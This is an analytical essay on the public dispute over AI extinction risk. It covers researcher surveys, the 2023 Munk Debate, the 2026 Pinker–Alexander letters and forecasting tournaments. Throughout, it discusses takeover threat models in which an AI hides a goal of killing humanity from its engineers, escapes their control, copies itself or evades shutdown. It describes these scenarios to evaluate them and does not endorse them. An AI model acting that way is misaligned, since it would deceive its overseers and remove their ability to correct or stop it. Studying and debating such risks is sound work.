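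The gap in how much the two sides care isn't a reason to side with the sceptics. The people who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer also cared far more than their opponents, and they were right. The gap also doesn't make a bad rebuttal any better once someone has written it.

In titotal's experience, good criticism gets little attention. In spring 2024, Thorstad's paper on the singularity hypothesis received modest approval and a few comments on the forum where risk advocates gather. At about the same time, a hostile magazine article about effective altruism, the charitable movement that funds much AI safety work, drew a great deal of discussion and a reply from Alexander. The comparison is a little unfair, because the article attacked the whole movement rather than one technical claim, as Thorstad's paper did. Still, it suggests that people who wanted better critics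 weren't doing much to encourage them.

### Who pays for rebuttals

One objection to titotal's theory is that sceptics have wealthy potential backers. A commenter on the post pointed out that some people have "immense financial incentive" to keep fears of extinction from becoming politically powerful. Fossil-fuel companies paid for polished arguments against climate science, so AI companies could presumably pay for good arguments against AI risk.

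The post's answer was "not yet". In 2024 these fears hadn't harmed the companies. They had helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, and some regulation might hurt smaller rivals more than the leaders. The commenter suggested that the companies were also silent because a careful rebuttal draws attention to the argument it rebuts. A company trying to stop a law may do better to spend its money on lobbyists than on philosophers.

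Lack of motive is a weaker excuse now that Amodei has proposed legal speed limits on self-improvement and leading figures in the industry are fighting over a slowdown. The post predicted that companies would fund sceptics once they faced rules with real force. If such rules come close to passing and wealthy opponents still produce nothing better than Huang's "0% chance", lack of motive will no longer explain why their arguments are weak. Barnett and colleagues, who have an automation company, show that people with a commercial interest can make a serious argument.

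Some of the largest offers of money to critics have come from funders who take the risk seriously. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI. FTX went bankrupt while the contest was open, and Nick Beckstead, who had announced the prizes, wrote that they were very unlikely to be paid.

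Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, ran its own contest the next year. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked entrants how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. According to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), the contest drew 135 entries, and most of the six winning titles were sceptical. The winners shared $225,000, and Open Philanthropy lists Quintin Pope, Belrose's co-author, among them. A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for research that challenged Open Philanthropy's views.

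So at least one funder paid for opposition, which is evidence against the idea that risk advocates don't want to hear it. But $225,000 averages about $1,700 across 135 entries, and most entrants got nothing. The post put funding for AI safety at about half a billion dollars, and the contest and the extra award together came to 0.06% of that. Prizes also don't support people while they do the work. In 2024, titotal knew of almost no organization devoted to scepticism about existential risk. The laboratory that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced in November 2026 comes closer than most, though it studies how AI spreads.

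### Whether sceptics know the argument

Many risk advocates suspect that sceptics haven't heard the argument. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. About three quarters had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Gates then presented the case for AI risk, including the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers called that argument valid, and 30 of the 55 had never heard of alignment. Those who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to agree.

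Those who disagreed said that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch the problems, that humans are misaligned with one another too, or that alignment needn't be perfect. Many of them were new to the subject, but their reasons are rough versions of the arguments that LeCun, Belrose and Pope, and Grace have made at length, so it would be hard to attribute their doubts to confusion.

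The interviews have limits. Gates didn't ask everyone every question, sometimes because a person seemed uninterested. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, without a systematic check. All the interviews took place before ChatGPT came out. Five or six months after their interviews, 51 per cent of participants said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but this was self-reported, and people may be inclined to tell a friendly interviewer that the talk was worthwhile.

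Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured familiarity more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of conference papers, and 111 answered. About two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, along with some from ordinary machine learning:

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
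|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue the intended goals | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals giving the same reasons to seek survival and resources | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI pursuing what people would want if they were wiser | 77% | 8% |

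In the survey, 21 per cent knew the idea of instrumental convergence at least fairly well. The abstract wrongly describes this as the share who had heard of it.

People who knew AI safety terms worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

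The data support that only weakly. The familiar group contained about 26 people, so 15 per cent is about four people. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and people already interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

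People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most of them hardly knew the phrase "instrumental convergence". Similarly, 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, even though it is a basic principle of their own field.

Field also tested whether reading would change people's minds. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short passages, three of which were warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences between the passages weren't statistically significant. This counts against the idea that ignorance is the main cause, but the test was weak, because each passage took less than five minutes to read and only about 22 people per group got past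 that stage.

Different standards of evidence may explain more. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that many machine-learning researchers don't treat literal extinction as a live possibility because the arguments for it are harder to make under stricter standards of evidence. Field's respondents raised this kind of objection. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that a trend on a graph can't predict the future. Better experiments might persuade these people, though more reading about thought experiments probably wouldn't.

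Some respondents to Field's survey thought that catastrophic risks were overstated but that researchers should still be concerned about them. 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Insults and motives

Yampolskiy lists names that critics have called people worried about AI, including "fearmongers", "AI weenies" and "paranoid". He then calls some critics deniers and compares the industry's researchers and executives to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. Pinker and Alexander were still insulting each other in 2026.

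The word "denialism" gets its force from climate science and doesn't fit AI risk well. Yampolskiy defines denial as unwarranted doubt about a scientific consensus, but the consensus he describes comes mainly from the AI safety community, whose members mostly joined because they were already worried. Climate scientists can be wrong about many things, but as titotal remarks, groupthink "can't make the reading of a thermometer go up". Yampolskiy partly concedes this, since he reserves "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing systems and accepts "scepticism" as a reasonable name for doubts about superintelligence, which nobody can yet test.

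Appeals to motive are just as common. Bengio writes that arguments for speed often come from very rich people and lobbies with money at stake. Huang suspects that the people giving the warnings have ulterior motives, and Andreessen calls some of them "bootleggers", meaning people who stand to profit from regulation. All three may be right about some of their opponents. The same suspicion applies to safety researchers, many of whom owe their salaries and friendships to a movement that takes the risk seriously. They would find it painful to conclude, in titotal's words, that "my heroes are foolish and all my friends should be fired".

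The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, answered a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The response divides his criticisms into eleven about the reasoning and eleven "outside-view" ones, which judge an idea by what it resembles and who believes it. MIRI accepts that appearances are useful evidence up to a point. Most people sensibly don't investigate when someone who looks like a crank predicts that UFOs will land in Greenland. But MIRI says that once people have heard the argument itself, its author's appearance should count for very little.

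The same rule applies to money. A reader who can check each step of an argument learns almost nothing more from the writer's financial interests. Motive matters when the reader can't check, as when Amodei says that people who build AI every day know why tidy theories about it fail, or when Coxon reports what his colleagues privately believe. It also matters in political disputes. Bengio's complaint that lobbyists have watered down AI laws, for example, is partly a claim about what the lobbyists want. The reasons titotal gives for writing against AI risk include annoyance at the influence of certain people and simple entertainment. A reader might therefore check the blog's quotations more carefully, but would still have to answer its arguments.

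## Two public debates: Munk in 2023, Pinker and Alexander in 2026

A live debate gives opponents some say in which of their arguments get answered, whereas most people who write about AI risk choose for themselves. On 22 June 2023 Canada's Aurea Foundation held a Munk Debate, one of a series of public debates in Toronto, on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it alongside Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a similar debate. Pinker refused, and the two exchanged long open letters instead.

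### Four speakers and one motion

Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short turn to reply. About 40 minutes of free discussion and closing statements followed. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) summarizes the four speakers' positions. Von Wendt argues that AI is an existential risk and admits to heavy bias, but Bengio read the summary and asked for only one substantial correction.

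| Speaker | Main argument | Superintelligence in the foreseeable future? | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Nobody can simply assume that superintelligence is impossible or will be safe | Yes | Over 10% |
| Bengio | ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed that it may be near, and people must face the danger in order to prevent it | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | – |
| LeCun | People won't build AI that isn't safe, and good people will have the better AI | Yes, but important elements are missing | About that of an asteroid wiping us out |
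| Mitchell | The fear has no basis in science and takes attention from present harms | No | Negligible |

The correction concerned the gap in Bengio's row, where the post had first given his estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio replied that this range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop where most people knew little or nothing about AI safety. Superhuman AI could arrive without causing a catastrophe, so the two probabilities may be far apart. An attentive listener taking notes confused them, so many people in the hall probably did too.

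LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side for different reasons. LeCun thought AI might reach human level in 5 to 20 years, about as soon as Bengio did, though not through language models. He opposed the motion because he trusted engineers to keep such machines obedient, as he had told Russell in 2019. Mitchell thought neither language models nor LeCun's research would produce anything dangerous in the foreseeable future. If LeCun was right about the pace, Mitchell's main reason was wrong. Von Wendt speculates that this difference helped them, because Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look moderate by comparison.

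All four speakers and the moderator discussed at length how soon dangerous AI could arrive and whether language models would lead to it. But the motion contains no date, and it covers AI research in general, including methods unrelated to language models. A proof that language models will never lead to dangerous AI would not have refuted it. A proof that superintelligence is 40 years away would not have refuted it either, since governments plan the storage of nuclear waste much further ahead than that. Bengio added to the confusion by stressing how ChatGPT had shortened his forecast, which gave the impression that people need to worry only if the forecast is short.

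The word "threat" in the motion could also be read in two ways. LeCun said there was no existential threat because people would deal with the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark said people had to recognize the threat in order to deal with it. These claims are compatible, since both sides could agree on every fact, including what people will do to prevent a disaster, and still disagree about whether to call the danger a threat. Mitchell argued in her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but this is a reason to vote against the motion only if one already thinks it is false.

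Von Wendt thought that neither opponent seemed familiar with standard ideas such as instrumental goals. He was wrong about LeCun, who had already argued with Russell about that idea. A commenter who watched the debate thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and accused Tegmark of attacking straw men, but still came away closer to Bengio's view. The commenter also admired LeCun for making a concrete prediction, that language models would soon be obsolete. More than three years later, the leading systems are still built around language models.

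### What the vote measured

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said the debate might change their minds. The moderator called this last figure extraordinary and possibly a record. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt first reported 61 to 39. The debate's web page later gave 64 to 36 and credited the opponents with a gain of 4 points rather than 3, presumably because of rounding. The side that gains support wins a Munk Debate, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although nearly two thirds of the voters still disagreed with them.

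Nobody in the discussion knew how many people had answered the email, and uneven response rates could explain a swing this small. Suppose nobody changed their mind, but half of the supporters replied and 57 per cent of the opponents did. In a hall of 1,000 people, that would produce 335 votes for the motion and 188 against, which is again 64 to 36. Viewers could also see a show of hands among the people seated behind the stage, which von Wendt counted as almost a tie.

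Even a perfect count would have favoured LeCun and Mitchell, because they started with fewer supporters and so had more people to win over. If each side persuades one in ten of the people who began on the other side, the motion loses 6.7 points and gains 3.3, ending at 63.6 per cent, which rounds to 64. We would therefore expect a result that looks like a narrow win for the sceptics if the two sides were equally persuasive.

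The 92 per cent and the small swing don't contradict each other, because a net change of 3 points could mean that 3 per cent of the audience switched, or that 20 per cent switched one way and 17 per cent the other. The organizers would have had to link each person's two votes to find out which. It's also easy to say that you might change your mind, and people who buy tickets to a debate probably like to think of themselves as open to argument.

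A yes-or-no vote also reveals little about how large people think the risk is. Tegmark put the chance of LeCun's asteroid at about one in 100 million, so his own estimate of more than 10 per cent was at least ten million times higher. A listener who thought the chance was one in a thousand disagreed greatly with both men but had to vote with one of them. The organizers would have learned much more by asking each person for a probability before the debate, just after it and a month later. They would also have needed a comparison group that hadn't watched, as Hoes and Gilardi had in their experiments with headlines. None of these measures would show which side was right, because bad arguments can persuade people too.

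### The rehearsal in 2022

Pinker, who teaches at Harvard, had doubted the case for AI risk long before Alexander challenged him. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate, and that they go together in humans because evolution is competitive. He also warned that fear of AI uses up resources and that constant talk of doom does psychological harm, and he noted that many earlier predictions of disaster had failed. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), Freitas-Groff replied that past mistakes can't refute every new worry, and that whether the resources are well spent depends on whether the risk is serious, which was the point in dispute.

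In June 2022 Alexander and Marcus argued about whether larger language models would outgrow the failings of GPT-3. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) describes emails on the subject among a group that also included Pinker. He writes that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In the comments on the post, some disappointed readers who loved Pinker's books quoted his remark about people who imagine that an intelligent tool will develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", and said he didn't seem to know about instrumental convergence. They had a point, because instrumental convergence doesn't require an AI to have any such lust.

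Pinker and Aaronson returned to the subject in July, when they debated what intelligence is. A sympathetic blog post, *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), connects Pinker's view with his research on verbs. English speakers can form "walked" by applying a rule, but they have to remember "went". To explain how children learn both, a psychologist has to describe particular mechanisms, and knowing how clever the child is overall helps little. Someone who has spent a career on such problems has good reason to doubt that intelligence is a single substance that a machine can have more and more of.

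### A challenge and a refusal

On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Coxon's resignation, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous". He offered to debate Pinker "anywhere, anytime", with a bet decided by an audience vote. In a second post that day, he accused Pinker of telling the public, or promoting others who told the public, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room.

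Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, answered on 26 September that he would "delope", a duelling term for firing into the ground. He called staged debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward "zingers and gotchas", turn into contests of dominance and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one, a Munk Debate in 2015, where by his account one of his opponents opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't find the experience edifying. He also asked why two people who value bets would bet on an audience's reaction rather than on a prediction they could check.

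In the letter, Pinker praises Alexander's brilliance and integrity, apologizes for any unintended offence, and denies ever criticizing him publicly or calling him names. He stands by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one about a paper-clip machine that uses human bodies as raw material, but says that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

That denial only partly answers the accusation, which was about what Pinker had said and shared about a whole group. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people who worry about AI start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious assumption after another, a "bad epistemic habit" they share with parts of the rationality and effective altruism movements. The criticism may be right, and it isn't a slur, but it is about how certain people think, and Alexander is one of the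 best-known writers in both movements.

### Mechanism or quantity

Pinker opens his letter with an argument about intelligence. He writes that believers in doom treat it as an amount of power that rises from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and finally an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can't know more about the world than observation and experiment have revealed.

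Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on 6 October that his case needs nothing so philosophical. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, he writes, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human beings. He then goes through Pinker's record:

- **2019:** Around the time of GPT-2, Pinker was already doubting that AI would become much more intelligent than it was.
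- **2022:** Marcus had shown that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected later models to get such questions right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do it.
- **2023:** Pinker remarked that AI couldn't tell that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. "I doubt it will improve exponentially," he said. By the time of Alexander's letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids.

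Quoting Pinker's old statements is fair, because he had used his theory of intelligence to predict what AI would fail to do, and the predictions were wrong. The errors don't refute the theory, which didn't rule out a language model learning to count trophies, but they show that the theory gave him little help in judging which problems the next model would solve. That is a reason to be wary when he uses the same theory to predict what AI won't do later.

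Alexander's forecast also has a gap. Each model in a series can be better than the last without the series ever reaching a given level, for example if each one closes half of the remaining distance to it. Alexander knows this and accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he argues that nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so just below human ability. This argument counters confidence that AI will stop there, but it doesn't give a reason to expect AI to far exceed human ability.

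Alexander draws on psychology to argue that intelligence is a real quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He cites studies that found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds. He also sees it in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-6 is weaker evidence than it seems. Each new GPT had more data, computing power and human effort behind it, so its abilities would tend to rise together even if each depended on a separate mechanism, just as children with bigger feet have bigger vocabularies because both grow with age. A better test would compare models of the same age and cost. Alexander's stronger evidence is that models often acquire skills that nobody specifically trained them in. Hanania,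 a political commentator who discussed the subject with Pinker by email, suggested that long quarrels about *g* had led people to imagine a single scale running through animals, humans and machines.

Intelligence can be a mechanism and still vary in amount, just as an engine suits some vehicles and not others but also has a certain horsepower. AI risk depends on whether enough of the dangerous abilities will improve together. Kapoor and Narayanan's team tested agents that could handle the engineering of a research project but not the judgement, which suggests that the improvement is uneven.

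Pinker's remark about observation and experiment is a stronger argument that the danger is limited. However intelligent a machine is, it can't deduce the result of an experiment that nobody has run. This seriously hinders plans that involve new biology or new materials, which need months or years in a laboratory. It hinders hacking much less, because an agent can see within seconds whether an attempt has worked.

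### The November essay

Pinker's second answer appeared in the magazine *Quillette* on 23 November. Alexander had written in his letter that he would love to read Pinker's words aloud on a stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) applies this method to Alexander's side. He starts with "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, and its passage in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

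Pinker then gets the forecast's date for the end of the world wrong. He writes that Alexander has not given dates, but that the forecast's writers called 2027 their most likely year when they published, and he points out that 2027 was about six weeks away. The passage he has just quoted puts the killing three years later. The forecast may well be wrong, but this mistake makes it look sillier than it is.

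The essay's list of doom stories seriously weakens the case for AI risk. 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation, includes Bostrom's nerve-gas factories and mosquito-like robots that emerge from every square metre of the Earth at once. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and gets an unwitting helper to mix the products in a beaker, creating microscopic machines that spread on the jet stream and enter everyone's blood. Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a weapon that gives each victim an average of twelve cancers. Each added detail makes such a story more vivid but less probable. Risk advocates can reply that the stories aren't meant as forecasts and that the AI would find a method nobody has thought of, but then the stories shouldn't make anyone more worried.

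Pinker goes on to list what would have to happen for AI to kill everyone:

1. Someone builds a superhuman AI that can invent such weapons by itself.
2. It adopts the goal, or the subgoal, of killing every human being.
3. It hides this from the engineers who build, test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
4. It obtains the physical means to kill more than 8 billion people, including those on islands, in submarines and in bunkers.
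5. It overcomes governments, armies, health services, other AI systems and everyone who wants to stay alive.
6. It carries out the whole plan without a fatal mistake.

He calculates that each of the six links would need a probability of about 82 per cent for the overall chance to be 30 per cent. The arithmetic is right, since 0.82 to the sixth power is about 0.30. It is also useful to ask Alexander how likely he thinks each link is, because he has published overall estimates of one in five and one in three. Anyone who gives a figure like that should be able to answer roughly.

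But the 82 per cent depends on where Pinker divides the chain. An AI that has defeated every army and health service has already done most of what link 6 describes, and it could hardly have done so without the means in link 4. If those three links count as one, the chain has four links, and each needs a probability of 74 per cent. Each probability is also conditional on the earlier links having happened. An AI may be unlikely to want to kill everyone, but if one does, and is as capable as link 1 requires, it is much less surprising that it hides its intentions.

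The first link is also too narrow. It requires an AI that can invent jet-propelled, time-delayed killer nanobacteria. That scenario is Yudkowsky's, but it is used to test Alexander's probability. The scenario Alexander co-wrote needs only germs, a chemical spray and drones.

The chain also describes a single AI making a single attempt. If 36 systems each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 30 per cent. Real systems wouldn't be independent, because a failed first attempt would put people on their guard and many systems would share the same weaknesses. Still, an estimate for the whole future has to include every powerful AI that anyone builds. And the chain covers only extinction. People could survive but never regain control, and that outcome wouldn't require link 2 or the death of the last submarine crew.

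### "Moods with decimal points"

Pinker thinks Alexander's probability is too high, and he also objects to such estimates in general. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, quotes Pinker's description of them as "moods with decimal points" and awards him the point. The economist Harford (2026) had made a similar complaint a month earlier in *The problem with P(doom)*, after Hubinger's estimate spread online. Harford suggests that people make up a number when the complications of AI are too hard to keep in their heads.

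The phrase is partly fair, because such figures are guesses. Alexander's own two figures differ by more than half, so neither deserves much weight. But Pinker could calculate his 82 per cent, by taking a sixth root, only because Alexander had stated a number. He could not have done so if Alexander had written only that the danger was "very real". Even a guessed probability commits its author to a specific claim that critics can examine.

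Robbins also reports that Pinker takes comfort in AI's dependence on chips and electricity that humans make, whereas Alexander expects people to hand control over to the machines. Pinker is describing the present and Alexander is making a forecast, so both could be right. They disagree about how long people will keep doing this work themselves. They also argued about whether AI can suffer, though none of the six steps depends on the answer. Alexander cited a "pain vector" inside a model and compared sceptics to surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic. Pinker called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved".

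Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins writes that both think AI is dangerous, want to regulate it and don't want to ban it. Alexander's position is more conditional than that, since Robbins also reports that he sees two possible futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Pinker wants safeguards that include making companies pay for the harm they cause. The introduction that 网易 prints with the translation says he wants attention on practical dangers such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and AI agents that get out of control. If Pinker counts runaway agents as a practical danger, he has accepted a good part of steps 2 and 3 of the risk argument.

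### How the two men did

Pinker meets the first requirement of a serious answer by naming the premise he denies, that intelligence is a single quantity that could grow into near-omniscience. His chain shows which other steps he expects to fail. He answers the best version of his opponents' case less well. Paper clips, jet-stream nanobots and the lust for domination are easy targets, and none of them appears in Grace's summary of the argument, which he could have used. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking sets out a chain of premises with a probability for each, which is very close to what Pinker asks of Alexander.

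To his credit, he gave reasons that could be tested, and two of his predictions failed. He had taken GPT-3's blunders as a sign of what language models couldn't do, so when those blunders disappeared, he should have raised his estimate of his own first link. The break-ins of summer 2026 should also raise his estimate of the third, at least for the part about escaping control.

Alexander states his premise too, and anyone can check it. If the next generation of models were no better than the last, despite much more computing power, that would count against him. But his premise only supports step 1 of the argument, that machines will become smarter than people, which is the easiest part to defend in 2026. Improvement from one GPT to the next is not evidence about whether such machines would have dangerous goals. He also chose an opponent whose predictions had held up poorly. He had faced a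 harder test in 2025, when he replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose theory allows capabilities to keep rising.

Both men made concessions. Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he felt a little bad about the podcasters and debating societies that had pestered Pinker since the challenge. But in the same letter he called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and said he looked forward to watching him squirm. Pinker apologized in September for any offence, but in November he published a long essay that makes Alexander's side look absurd.

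### The stage and the page

The Munk Debate supports part of Pinker's case against staged debates. It forced a complicated subject into two sides, so one vote covered both LeCun's view and Mitchell's, which contradict each other. It gives less support to what he says about point-scoring. Von Wendt was disappointed by the result but thought the event was fair and well run, and recalled Bengio and Tegmark as polite throughout.

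The written exchange between Pinker and Alexander still became the kind of dominance contest that Pinker blames on live debate. Alexander had ten days to write his answer and chose to keep the insults in. He had said openly that he wanted a debate for the satisfaction of confronting Pinker, not to find out who was right.

A better reason to make people answer in public is that a letter-writer can choose what to reply to, whereas everyone sees a speaker dodge a direct question. When Pinker denied calling Alexander names, an opponent on the same stage could have read out the remark about a "bad epistemic habit" and asked him about it at once. In their letters, Alexander's reply took ten days and Pinker's next one seven weeks, by which time most readers had surely forgotten the exact wording of the accusation. A live opponent could also have interrupted the sentence about 2027 to say that the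 killing happens in 2030.

Letters are easier to check than a live debate. A reader can compare Pinker's sentence about 2027 with the passage he quotes, or recalculate the 82 per cent with two links merged into one. Even at the Munk Debate, the mistake about Bengio's estimate came to light because von Wendt wrote it down and Bengio read it. But the letters are long. Alexander's ran to ten thousand words by Pinker's count, and *Quillette* estimates that the November essay takes 52 minutes to read. Robbins complains that the public sees a frightened man and a calm man and has little idea what they are arguing about.

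Four days after the essay came out, Pinker discussed it on the podcast of Michael Shermer, who shares his doubts. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) promised listeners closer scrutiny of the doomers' arguments. An interview with a like-minded host avoids the zingers, but it lacks an opponent who knows where the argument is weak.

Alexander and Pinker could have kept the direct questions and dropped the audience. Each could have sent the other five numbered questions, with a 200-word limit per answer and an editor to send back any answer that avoided the question. Pinker's suggestion that they bet on something they could check would have fitted easily into this format. In 2022 they disagreed about what the next language model would be able to do, and they had the answer a year later.

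## Joint papers, paired forecasts and the record of predictions

The Forecasting Research Institute has paid people who disagree about AI to question one another at length and state their beliefs as probabilities. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the institute's researchers, said it did this because people at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter, but hardly anyone states the belief they are starting from.

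### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about nuclear weapons, disease and AI, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. They competed in teams for money. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers wanted to reward persuasion as well as accuracy. A forecaster did well partly by writing reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

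The median AI expert's final forecast was a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either group. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, since a wrong forecast for 2100 won't embarrass anyone soon. In support of the second explanation, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

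The overestimate suggests bias. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because someone who expects AI to be harmless until it far surpasses people would make the same forecasts.

Scott Alexander suggested a simpler explanation in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten. He thought that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. The institute designed its next project partly to test this explanation.

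### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on that project, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. The organizers found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

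The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Every two weeks they also held video calls in pairs, and each person had to summarize the other's position. They received an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 per cent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The discussion explained little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

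The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for a million years. A future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines would not count, although many risk advocates fear that too. One concerned participant lowered a forecast for this reason, after coming to think takeover was more likely than collapse. But the definition doesn't explain most of the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups. When the organizers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the concerned median was 32 per cent and the sceptical median was 1 per cent.

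Both groups could state the other side's best arguments much as the other side would have. This is good evidence that these sceptics had heard the case for concern about AI, and better evidence than a survey of which technical terms people recognize. But people can repeat an argument without appreciating how strong it is, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The project also had only 22 participants, whom the organizers chose because they disagreed so strongly.

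### How much a crux is worth

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. They and the organizers came up with about 250, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising ones.

Rosenberg and colleagues explain the scoring with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does, her forecast will rise to 28 per cent. Her two possible future forecasts have to average out to her present one, so if it doesn't, her forecast must fall to 15.7 per cent:

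0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20

The answer will therefore raise Alice's forecast by 8 points or lower it by 4.3, with an average change of 5.6 points. The project's scores use a logarithmic scale, on which a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent can count for more than a change from 15 to 18 per cent. On that scale, the answer is worth about 2 per cent as much to Alice as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. This would have made the question one of the better ones in the project.

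A question can also bring two people closer together. The best one for this was about METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. These are the forecasts of a typical pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

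| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
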